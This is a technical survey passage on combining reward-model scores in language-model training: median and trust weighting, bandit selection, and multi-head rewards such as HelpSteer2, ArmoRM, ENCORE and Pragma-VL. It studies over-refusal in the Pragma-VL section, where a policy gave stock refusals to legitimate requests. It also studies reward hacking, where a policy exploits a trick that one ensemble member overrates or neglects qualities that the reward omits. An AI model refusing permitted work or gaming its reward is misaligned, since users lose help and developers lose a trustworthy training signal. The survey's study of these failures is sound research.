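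The minimum and the variance penalty treat high and low outliers differently. The minimum discards the inflated score and keeps the low score that warns of a problem, but one mistakenly low score would also give a good answer a low reward. Under the variance penalty, if four members agree and the fifth scores the answer D points higher, the reward changes by $D/5 - 0.08D^2$. This is at most 0.125 and is negative once D exceeds 2.5. If the fifth member's score is D points lower, both terms reduce the reward, and the reduction has no limit. Under the distance rule, the fifth member can move the reward by only about 0.04 in either direction. The distance rule therefore suits members whose errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, but it is a poor choice for detecting rare dangers.

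A minimum weight is only a compromise. With a minimum of 5%, the reward in the first case rises from 0.23 to 0.31, so some of the inflation returns. The reward in the second case falls from 0.21 to 0.10 but is still positive.

The rule also exaggerates narrow majorities. If three members score an answer 0 and two score it 1, the mean is 0.40 but the rule gives 0.08, even though the three may share an error.

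### What the rule adds to the median

In both cases, the distance rule's result is within 0.02 of the plain median, so tests of the median are relevant evidence, and they are not encouraging. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to be helpful, using ensembles of their largest reward models with shared pretraining, the median and the mean both led to a final score of 2.15 at a KL penalty of 0.05. At a penalty of 0.01, the median scored 2.47 and the mean 2.56. With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the score from about 1.45 to 0.15 for the median and from 1.50 to 0.04 for the mean, so the median prevented very little of the collapse.

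The full rule adds memory, so a member that often disagrees loses weight on later answers too. But averaging over a batch makes the rule slow to respond to a new exploit. Suppose each of five members is usually 0.1 from the median, and one of them is 1.75 above it on answers that contain a certain trick. When 2% of answers contain the trick, that member's target weight is still 19%, barely below an equal share of 20%. The trick then adds about 0.33 points to the reward, which strongly reinforces its use. The target weight falls to 5% only when about half the answers contain the trick. Smoothing adds a further delay. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the weight takes about seven batches to move halfway to a new target.

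The exponential formula resembles Hedge, a standard algorithm for combining experts. After each round, Hedge multiplies the weight of expert i by $e^{-\varepsilon \ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss from that expert's advice. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that Hedge's average loss approaches that of the best expert in hindsight. This guarantee requires an observed loss for every expert. If a developer uses distance from the median as the loss, the guarantee compares Hedge with the member that stays closest to the median, which may not be the most accurate.

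### Weighting by confidence

Some published methods use a member's confidence to set its weight, and ignore how far its score is from the others. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, did this for simulated robots. Each reward model first encodes the robot's situation and action as a bell curve in several dimensions, then computes a reward from a point drawn from that curve. A penalty in training keeps the encodings close to one fixed standard curve. A model that knows nothing about an input should produce something like the standard curve, so the researchers took the KL divergence from it, $D_k$, as a measure of confidence:

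$$w_k = \frac{e^{D_k}}{\sum_j e^{D_j}}$$

Three models with divergences of 3, 2 and 2 get weights of 58%, 21% and 21%. However, if the member that gave the inflated score of 2.0 were also the most confident, this formula would increase its influence.

The comparisons came from 100 simulated annotators who made various kinds of mistakes. In a walking task, an existing algorithm called PEBBLE scored about 1,000 with a perfect annotator and about half that with the imperfect ones. The new method recovered almost all of the lost score. Training fluctuated severely with plain averaging of the reward models. Confidence weights made it more stable, but Xue and colleagues showed this comparison only for the walking task. In a running task, increasing the strength of the penalty on the encodings from 1 to 100 raised the score from about 200 to nearly 600.

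*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) brought confidence weights into language-model training. Two language models act as judges and rate each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric, a list of criteria. The probabilities that each judge assigns to the five ratings are used to calculate its expected rating $E$ and variance $V$. A judge's weight is proportional to $1/(1+V)$. If one judge assigns all its probability to 4 and the other splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, their expected ratings are 4 and 3, their variances are 0 and 4, and the combined rating is 3.83.

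A second mechanism deals with disagreement between the judges. When their ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, the method replaces the answer's reward with the average for its group. The answer's advantage in GRPO is then zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, a 4-billion-parameter model scored as follows after training:

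| Judges and weights | All answers kept | Disputed answers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, equal weights | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 | 0.364 |

Without dropping answers, neither ensemble beat the best single judge, which scored 0.339. With dropping, the second pair of judges scored 0.364 with confidence weights and 0.295 with equal weights. Part of that difference may arise because the confidence-weighted version uses expected ratings, which are finer than the whole numbers in the equal-weight version.

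The results look fragile. On a 1,000-question subset, the first pair scored 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.251 with 14%. The score fell at 2% but rose at 5% for no obvious reason, so luck in individual training runs may explain some of the gains. On graduate-level science questions, where the researchers repeated training five times, the full method scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

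Liu and colleagues caution that dropping disputed answers may discard cases in which only one judge correctly flags a safety problem. In the drug-dose example, though, dropping the dangerous answer does less damage than the distance rule, because it leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged. The distance rule gives that answer a positive reward, which can reinforce it.

### Learning whom to trust along with the reward

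Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each expert who compares the behaviour of simulated robots. Their method fits the trust values and a shared reward $R$ to the comparisons at the same time. The predicted probability that expert k prefers behaviour i to behaviour j is

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k (R_i-R_j)}}$$

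A trust of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With a trust of 0, the expert's choices carry no information. A negative trust reverses the choices, so an expert who is reliably wrong still provides useful information.

Each update to an expert's trust depends on whether the expert agrees with the current reward. Suppose an expert has a trust of 0.5 and the two behaviours differ by two points of reward. Under the model, the expert prefers the higher-scoring behaviour 73% of the time. An agreement raises trust by 0.54 times the learning rate, and a disagreement lowers it by 1.46 times the learning rate. On such comparisons, trust therefore rises only if the expert agrees more than 73% of the time.

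Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value fits the comparisons equally well, so the comparisons alone can't determine which direction is right. The method therefore starts with zero reward for everything and equal trust in everyone, which lets the majority set the initial direction. It found the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one who systematically reversed preferences, but never with one reliable expert and three who reversed preferences. When it started from large random rewards instead, it succeeded in only 36% of runs with the reliable majority.

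The learned trust values helped in robot control. In a task that required sweeping an object into a hole, where one of four experts always reversed its answers, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice the rate of the best competing method. Training on the true reward gave 100%. An expert who always reversed its answers was more useful than one who answered at random. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, training with two reliable experts, two random ones and one who always reversed its answers produced a score of 533, compared with 263 when the fifth expert also answered at random.

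This approach assumes everyone is judging the same thing. Hosseini and colleagues warn that when people hold different values, negative trust could override a legitimate minority view. In a reward-model ensemble, a safety model that consistently disagreed with several helpfulness models could likewise get negative trust, which would raise the policy's reward for unsafe answers.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, update trust in human annotators while training a language model directly on their comparisons, a method known as direct preference optimization (DPO). If annotator k has an estimated reliability of $\eta_k$ and the policy currently gives probability $p$ to the annotator's choice being right, then the estimated probability that the label is correct is

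$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k+(1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

Training moves $p$ toward $w$, and $\eta_k$ toward the average $w$ of annotator $k$'s labels. The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, by up to 7 points. Convergence of the estimates to the annotators' true reliability has been proven only under the assumption that the model's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated.

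*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates annotators' reliability only once, before training, with a version of the Dawid–Skene method. It then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. The full method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. Correcting the labels without the extra weighting reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from that correction.

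### Choosing one reward model for each batch

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, use one reward model at a time. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while paying to play them. For each batch of prompts, the algorithm picks the reward model with the highest value of

$$c^\top\theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1}c}$$

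Here $c$ is a list of numbers that represents the prompts. The first term predicts how useful model $k$ will be for them. The second uses the record of past trials in $A_k$ to give a bonus to models that the algorithm has rarely tried on similar prompts. The chosen model ranks the policy's answers, and the policy trains on pairs of better and worse ones. The algorithm then updates its prediction using the training loss. A low loss counts as success because it means the policy has learned to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

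The researchers used four reward models with 7 billion parameters each and compared LASeR with several ensembles. These are average accuracies on three sets of reasoning questions:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of scores | 73.7% | 57.2% |
| Weights updated after every batch | 74.1% | 58.0% |
| Single model with the best leaderboard score | 74.9% | 59.3% |
| Training only on pairs where members agree most | 75.4% | 59.1% |
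| LASeR | 76.3% | 60.7% |

The second row describes the closest published test of a dynamic weighted ensemble in language-model training. It used multiplicative weights, the family of algorithms that includes Hedge, but Nguyen and colleagues don't specify what counted as a member's loss. The ensemble improved on the plain average by less than one point and did worse than the top-ranked model alone. The method in the fourth row uses consensus to select training pairs and doesn't change the members' weights. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with the proposed rule, which bases weights on distance from the ensemble's median.

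LASeR's advantage may have little to do with changes in the policy. The researchers froze a selector trained on general chat prompts and used it to train a new policy on the reasoning questions. Average accuracy was 76.2%, almost the same as with continual updates. This suggests that LASeR helps mainly by matching reward models to types of prompt. On mathematical prompts, for example, it chose a Qwen model about half the time, but on creative writing it favoured two others.

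A variant that updated the selector using the true difference in correctness between preferred and rejected answers reached only 73.9%. Better information about accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy, although this result appears to come from a single training run.

### Feedback loops and moving rewards

A low training loss can also mean that a reward model gives higher scores to what the policy already tends to write. A selector that favors low loss may then keep choosing that model, and training will strengthen the tendency. Nguyen and colleagues warn of a similar problem when a reward model and the policy are based on the same language model.

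Cao and colleagues' reliability formula can produce a loop too. Suppose an annotator starts with a reliability of 0.80 but keeps making choices that the policy gives only a 10% chance of being right. If the policy stays the same, the first full update lowers the annotator's reliability to 0.31 and the second to 0.05. Once reliability falls below 0.5, training pushes the policy away from the annotator's choices, which is right if the annotator is careless but wrong if the policy is mistaken. Smaller updates slow this process but don't reverse it.

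The distance rule can create a feedback loop when most members overrate a confident tone. As the policy becomes more confident, the scores of the one member that penalizes overconfidence move further from the median. That member loses weight, so the ensemble penalizes overconfidence even less.

Changing weights also make progress harder to measure. The answer with the inflated score gets a reward of 0.57 under equal weights and 0.23 under the distance rule, so a rising average reward may reflect better answers, new weights or both. Developers can separate these effects by also scoring the policy's answers with a fixed set of weights that isn't used in training.

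The weights should stay the same across all answers to the same prompt. Suppose four members score both of two answers 0, while the fifth scores the first 0.5 and the second 2.0. If the distance rule recalculates the weights for each answer, the first gets a combined reward of 0.042 and the second 0.009. The second gets less even though no member scored it lower. This can't happen if both answers use the same weights.

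### Fresh labels from the current policy

A developer has to check some answers to find out whether a member that has left the consensus is wrong. At regular intervals during training, the developer can sample answers from the current policy, obtain trusted labels for them, remeasure each member's accuracy and recalculate the weights. Old test data can't replace this step. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), for example, reports accuracy separately for answers written by the policy and answers from an existing dataset.

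Large drops in accuracy take fewer pairs to detect than small ones. Checking 50 pairs is usually enough to detect a fall from 90% to 60%, while a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 300.

Distance from the median can help decide which answers to label first. In the two worked cases, one trusted label would show whether the lone member had made a mistake or noticed a danger. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking disagreement and looking for answers with unusually high rewards but weak independent support. Some labels should go to randomly chosen answers, including ones on which every member agrees, because labeling those is the only way to find errors that all members share. If disputed answers are overrepresented among the labeled answers, the developer has to correct for this when calculating accuracy, or every member will look worse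 than it is.

For tasks with known solutions, developers can check every answer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did so for all 25,600 answers in each training run of a small Qwen model, with an answer key that played no part in the reward. The reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. The judge's average calibration error, the gap between its estimates and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat throughout training, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. So a reward doesn't always become less accurate during training, and when checks show that it hasn't, changing the weights would only add noise.

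If the checks show that several members have become unreliable, new weights may not be enough, because every available score may be poor. The developer can then use the same labels to retrain the reward models. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes such retraining as a recurring step in newer forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer should hold back some labels to test the new models.

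## Splitting reward into dimensions and learning to combine them

Weighting by accuracy or by distance from the consensus combines scores for the same quality. Scores for different qualities, such as correctness and clarity, need weights that reflect how much each quality matters. Keeping these scores separate helps a developer see why an answer earned its reward, but training still requires combining them into a single number.

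### Several scores from one network

A developer can train a separate reward model for each dimension, but one network with several outputs is much cheaper. The network reads the prompt and the answer and represents them as a long list of numbers, $h(x,y)$. Each output, called a head, computes its score from that list, usually as a weighted sum:

$$r_k(x,y) = a_k^\top h(x,y) + b_k$$

In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers, so 19 such heads add only about 78,000 parameters. But the heads share everything before the last step, so if the network fails to detect an invented fact, every head may overrate the answer.

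Overall comparisons don't record why people preferred an answer, so the heads need a label for each attribute. These labels are often ratings on a fixed scale, and training reduces the squared difference between each head's score and the rating. Ratings also show how far apart two answers are, whereas a pair rated 1 and 5 produces the same comparison as a pair rated 2 and 3. A rating of 4 means roughly the same thing for every prompt, unlike a Bradley–Terry score of 4.

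Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA published *HelpSteer*, a dataset of 37,000 examples rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They did this partly because a model trained on overall preferences can learn to favour long answers just because they are long. Rating verbosity separately lets the model learn about length without treating it as quality.

### A fixed weighted sum

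NVIDIA's next dataset came with a widely used example of fixed weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with five heads, each predicting a rating from 0 to 4. They combined three of the scores:

$$R = 0.65\,r_{\text{helpfulness}} + 0.80\,r_{\text{correctness}} + 0.45\,r_{\text{coherence}}$$

Complexity and verbosity got no weight. If two answers both score 4 for coherence, one with 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness gets a combined score of 6.95, while one with 4 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness gets 6.80.

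Coherence influences the combined reward less than its weight suggests. Most answers in the dataset were coherent, so the coherence ratings had a standard deviation of 0.65, about half that of helpfulness or correctness. Multiplying each dimension's weight by the standard deviation of its ratings gives 0.83 for helpfulness, 1.02 for correctness and 0.29 for coherence.

The researchers chose these weights because they best separated better answers from worse ones in RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 answer pairs. The weights therefore reflect the judgements behind RewardBench, and the benchmark is a less independent test of the finished model.

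On the main RewardBench categories, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.8%. The same Llama model scored 79.1% when trained on Open Assistant, an older public dataset, and 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter version scored 92.0%, the highest result in June 2024.

Training a policy on the weighted sum with PPO raised its score on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by GPT-4, from 7.96 to 8.13. But its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%, even though correctness had the largest weight. Wang, Dong and colleagues suspect that the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

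A reward model can be highly accurate without separate outputs. A later NVIDIA model, also trained on HelpSteer2 data, outputs a single number. In October 2024 it scored 94.1% on RewardBench, according to NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* page, compared with 92.0% for the much larger model with five heads. The two models differ in several ways, so this doesn't show that a single output is better.

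### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights give safety the same importance in a question about algebra as in a question about explosives. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, addressed this with ArmoRM, a reward model that chooses its weights after reading the prompt. They built it in four steps:

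1. They collected ratings for 19 objectives from eight datasets. These included general qualities such as truthfulness, a yes-or-no safety label, and five qualities of computer code. They rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1.
2. They took an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, kept its network fixed, and fitted 19 heads by linear regression. Each answer had ratings for only some objectives, so the regression ignored the missing ones.
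3. They corrected each score for its tendency to reward length.
4. They trained a small additional network to turn the prompt into 19 weights.

The correction in the third step subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score:

$$r_k' = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

It sets $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score and the verbosity score have zero correlation across a reference set of answers. It uses rank correlation, but ordinary correlation gives a simple formula, $\lambda_k = \rho_k\sigma_k/\sigma_{\text{verbosity}}$. If helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.2, verbosity has one of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.4, then $\lambda$ is 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times verbosity from helpfulness gives 0.22 for an answer with 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.60 for verbosity. A less wordy answer with 0.65 and 0.45 gets 0.29, so it now ranks higher.

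The correction can remove too much, because the extra content in some long answers makes them more helpful. Zero correlation in the reference set also doesn't guarantee zero correlation in the answers of a policy that has learned to exploit the reward.

The network in the fourth step, called a gating network, outputs positive weights $g_k(x)$ that sum to one, and the reward is $\sum_k g_k(x)\,r_k'$. Unlike the gates described earlier, it doesn't switch rewards on and off. Suppose there are only two objectives, helpfulness and safety. A detailed answer scores 0.9 and 0.2 on them, and a cautious answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the detailed answer gets the higher reward, 0.83 against 0.45. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which would suit a riskier prompt, the cautious answer does, 0.80 against 0.34.

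All answers to a prompt share the same weights, so raising a corrected score can never lower an answer's reward. But the weights may be unsuitable if the network misinterprets the prompt. For example, a dangerous request phrased as a chemistry exercise could get weights suited to homework.

The gating network learned from ten datasets of preferred and rejected answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Nobody had to specify the right weights for any prompt. The RewardBench results were as follows, with older test sets included in the overall score at half weight:

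| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, 8 billion parameters | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 96.9% | 76.8% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 89.0% |
| HelpSteer2, 70 billion | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 86.3% |
| HelpSteer2, 340 billion | 95.8% | 87.1% | 91.5% | 93.7% | 89.3% |

ArmoRM nearly matched a model more than 40 times its size, and it beat the single-score model that supplied its network by 5.4 points. It is unclear how much of that gain came from prompt-dependent weights, because ArmoRM also learned from additional data, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues didn't test it with fixed weights or without the length correction. They also didn't train a policy on its scores.

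### DMoERM: a separate model for each task

ArmoRM uses the same heads for every prompt and changes only their weights. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) instead uses a different reward model for each kind of task, because training on one kind of task seemed to interfere with judging another. A reward model trained only on role-play chose the answer people preferred in 56.7% of role-play pairs, but only 52.0% when chitchat and creative writing were added to its training data. Accuracy fell similarly on the other two tasks, though all these accuracies were close to chance.

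DMoERM scores an answer in three stages:

1. A small classifier assigns the prompt to one of five tasks: text creation, role-play, objective questions, subjective questions or chitchat.
2. The reward model for that task examines five or six capabilities, each with its own small set of additional parameters. For role-play, they include empathy, conversational sense and richness of content.
3. Another small network combines the results into one reward.

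DMoERM routes each prompt to a single model, so a misclassified prompt goes to the wrong one. Each capability has a score that people can inspect, but the final network takes as input the longer internal representations behind those scores. This lets it use relationships between capabilities that single numbers would lose, but makes the reward somewhat harder to interpret, because the inspectable scores no longer determine it.

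People labeled overall preferences, and Baidu's language model Ernie Bot labeled preferences on each capability. Quan had Ernie Bot judge every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and kept only the pairs on which the two judgments agreed. In test data, the role-play model matched between 80% and 86% of the remaining Ernie Bot labels. Its accuracy on people's overall preferences was 56% before the capability training and 68% at the end. The capability figures are higher partly because the filter removed the difficult pairs.

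DMoERM was 6 to 8 points more accurate than competing methods, including ensembles that took the mean, the minimum, or the mean with a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n selection of role-play answers, those ensembles all showed some overoptimization, while DMoERM's results remained stable between 8,000 and 60,000 answers per prompt. DMoERM also did best when Quan trained a policy with PPO. In both tests, a larger reward model measured true quality.

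Every method in the comparison used the same human preferences, but only DMoERM also learned from Ernie Bot's labels. Some of its advantage may therefore come from this extra information rather than from the division into tasks and capabilities.

### ENCORE: less weight for scattered ratings

Learned weights require labelled preferences and can be hard to interpret. Li, Chen and colleagues proposed ENCORE, a method that sets weights from the ratings alone, in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025). AAAI published the work as *ENCORE* (2026).

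The researchers chose ten safety rules, on matters such as privacy, hate speech and cybercrime. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated about 140,000 answers from 0 to 1 on each rule. Some rules produced ratings concentrated on a few values, and others produced scattered ones. Entropy measures this scatter. If a rule gives rating $z$ a share $p(z)$ of the time, its entropy is

$$H_k = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

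A rule that always gives the same rating has an entropy of zero. For a given number of possible ratings, entropy is highest when the rule uses them all equally often.

Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the answer people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. It was −0.89 in a test with 20 rules and a smaller rating model. ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

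$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau$ set to 2. Suppose one rule rates 90% of answers 1 and the rest 0, while another spreads its ratings evenly over five values. Their entropies are 0.33 and 1.61, so their weights are 66% and 34%. The adjustment is mild. With 11 possible ratings, the largest weight can be only 3.3 times the smallest.

Li and colleagues supported the formula with an argument about what training would do if it learned the weights instead. Let $\psi_k$ be the rating on rule k, $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ the preferred and rejected answers in pair i, and $p_i$ the predicted probability of the actual choice. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss for one weight is

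$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = -\sum_i (1-p_i)\big[\psi_k(y_i^+)-\psi_k(y_i^-)\big]$$

If a rule's ratings are unrelated to people's choices, the differences in brackets average about zero. Training then doesn't push the weight consistently up or down, so a weight that starts near zero stays there.

This is true of uninformative rules, but high entropy doesn't make a rule uninformative. A rule that used five ratings equally often and always rated the better answer higher would have maximum entropy and perfect accuracy. ENCORE would give almost twice as much weight to a rule that rated 90% of answers 1 and the rest at random. The case for the method therefore depends on the observed correlation, which might not hold for other rules or raters.

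On the safety part of RewardBench, the method was more accurate than the alternatives:

| Scoring method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 82.7% |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5% |
| Ten rules, ArmoRM-style gating network | 86.0% |
| Average of the five rules with the lowest entropy | 87.3% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% |

Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five component tests, where accuracy on questions that a model should refuse to answer rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, ENCORE preferred the helpful answer only 72.4% of the time. The 2025 version of the paper also reports success with a different starting model, but the component scores for that test are identical to those of the five-rule average above and don't match the stated total. All of these tests measured how well the method ranks pairs of answers, and none involved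 training a policy.

ENCORE also treats reliability as if it were importance. One rule with especially scattered ratings required the answer to "condemn violence", which is hard to apply to an answer that has nothing to do with violence. ENCORE gave the rule less weight because of this scatter, although nobody had decided that violence mattered less than, say, intellectual property. Rewording the rule would be a better remedy.

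### Pragma-VL: training the combined score with its parts

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses models that read both images and text, and trains a reward model to learn the overall score and its components together. GPT-4o rated answers from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and chose one of five pairs of weights for each prompt. The pairs ranged from 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.0 for harmlessness on a harmless request to 0.0 and 1.0 on an explicitly dangerous one.

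For a moderately risky request, the weights are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness. A clearly harmful answer that does exactly what the user asked might score 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, for a total of −0.8. Under the rating instructions, a refusal without an explanation scores −1 and 0, for a total of −0.3. A refusal that explains the risk and suggests a safe alternative scores 2 for harmlessness, so its total is 1.4 even if it scores 0 for helpfulness.

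Wen and colleagues compared three reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One had a single head for the overall score. Another first learned helpfulness and harmlessness scores, then fed them into a small combining network while everything else stayed fixed. The design they adopted trained three heads at once, for helpfulness, harmlessness and the overall score. They then used each reward model to train a policy with GRPO. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the original model, which by definition has a win rate of 50%:

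| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Single head | 79.1% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 37.3% |
| Two heads and a combining network | 85.5% | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.5% |
| Three heads trained together | 96.3% | 58.5% | 65.1% | 38.8% |
| Three heads, full method | 96.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 31.7% |

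The policy trained with the single head learned to give the same stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests. Attacks succeeded less often, but the policy had become almost useless. The labels penalized unexplained refusals, but the reward model failed to learn this penalty. A separate helpfulness score might have revealed the problem during training.

The full method first teaches the policy to recognise dangerous images, an advantage the rival reward models may not have had. In the fourth row, which leaves this stage out, the three heads still did better than the combining network. The researchers had also added a single-head model's stock answers to the reward-model training data as examples of bad answers, which may have helped prevent the same failure.

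Training the heads together can help because the component ratings give the heads' shared network more information. Wen and colleagues present a proof that this design always has the lowest error, but for errors in predicting preferences, the proof shows only that an upper bound is smaller, which doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

GPT-4o rated each answer five times, and the method shifts weight toward the dimension on which its ratings agreed more. If the initial weights favour helpfulness and the harmlessness ratings vary more, the adjustment moves the weight on harmlessness toward zero. An answer whose risks are hard to judge can then get most of its reward for helpfulness, even though uncertainty about harm might be a reason for more caution.

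### The price of readable scores

Collecting good ratings for several attributes takes a lot of work. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 people rated some 21,000 answers, at least three people per answer, and the researchers discarded about half of the annotations. Agreement about helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 in the first round to 0.79 in the final data. Agreement about coherence reached only 0.43, so some heads learned from much noisier labels than others.

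Separate ratings can also improve people's overall judgements. Quan found that asking annotators to assess individual capabilities first raised their agreement on the overall preference by about 5 points and slowed them by only about 10%. Labels from a language model cost less than human ones, but DMoERM's still cost about $3,000. Training DMoERM for a single task took about 80 hours of GPU time, eight times as much as an ordinary reward model of the same size. A head trained on another model's labels also learns that model's mistakes.

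A reward model can have readable outputs without having a readable network. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) estimated how much each part of ArmoRM's network added to the reward, then swapped each part's activity between better and worse answers to measure how much the reward actually changed. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.03. A developer can see that ArmoRM gave an answer a high truthfulness score, but the estimated contributions of the network's parts are a poor guide to what produced that score.

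### Different names for the same impression

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.94. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that once nearly all answers are coherent, helpfulness depends mainly on correctness. Annotators may instead form one overall impression and let it influence every rating. The correlation alone is consistent with both explanations.

NVIDIA's weighted sum has three terms, but when applied to the human ratings, it has a correlation of at least 0.95 with the helpfulness rating alone. Moving weight between helpfulness and correctness would change the ranking of few answers in this dataset. Those few may be important, since they include helpful-sounding answers with factual errors, but a reward model trained on few such answers has little opportunity to learn the difference between helpfulness and correctness.

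Equal weights can also overcount a quality that several heads measure. ArmoRM has separate heads for correctness and truthfulness because different raters produced the labels using different instructions. If each of its 19 heads had the same weight, factual accuracy would count at least twice. The gating network can learn to compensate, but anyone choosing weights by hand should assign them to such heads as a group.

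### Qualities missing from the list

A weighted sum gives no credit for qualities that its dimensions miss. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses this problem using a model in which several attributes contribute to a person's well-being, limited resources constrain them all, and the objective includes only some of them. The paper derives conditions under which continued optimization makes the person's well-being arbitrarily low.

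A small example shows how this happens. Suppose three qualities matter equally, the true value of an answer is the sum of their logarithms, and a policy has three units of effort to divide among them. The reward counts only two of the qualities:

| Effort on each rewarded quality | Effort on the missing quality | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
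| 1.45 | 0.10 | 0.74 | −1.56 |
| 1.495 | 0.01 | 0.80 | −3.80 |

The reward never exceeds 0.81, but the true value falls without limit as the policy shifts its last bit of effort away from the quality missing from the reward. Better estimates of the two rewarded qualities wouldn't prevent this. The missing quality might be candour about uncertainty, which takes up space that a policy could use to sound more helpful.

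Nadaf's software includes a check for this problem, based on work by Wang and Huang (2026). The check compares a list of desired qualities with a set of tests and flags qualities that the tests barely measure, but it can't flag a quality that nobody listed. An overall rating can provide some protection, because people may mark an answer down for a fault that no specific dimension covers. An overall head is therefore worth keeping even when it correlates strongly with the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that updating the objective over time can lead to better outcomes, which supports adding dimensions when developers notice a policy neglecting something.

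### Whose preferences the weights express

Weights fitted to people's choices depend on whose choices are in the data, even though fitting can make them look like measurements. Suppose two answers differ only by one point of verbosity, and 70% of people prefer the shorter one. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives a verbosity weight of log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, and training then pushes the policy toward short answers for everyone. If people are evenly split, the weight is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared about length.

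A gating network can learn different weights for different prompts, but it gives the same weights to two people who ask the same question and want different things. HelpSteer2's annotators were all in the United States, and the paper warns that the data may be less useful for people elsewhere. In Pragma-VL, the researchers wrote the instructions for choosing weights and GPT-4o applied them.

Separate scores at least let developers change the weights without collecting new ratings. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) similarly defines many targets, each a particular combination of the five HelpSteer2 attributes, and tests how well a model can adapt to each one.

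## Adjusting the weights of dimensions during training

A developer who scores several qualities separately can keep the importance weights fixed or change them during training. Researchers argue for changing them because a fixed weighted sum can miss some of the possible trade-offs between dimensions, and because a policy learns some dimensions sooner than others.

### Trade-offs that a fixed sum misses

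Suppose training can produce three policies with the average scores below. The last three columns give the weighted sum of each policy's scores for different weights on helpfulness, with the rest of the weight on safety.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
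| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

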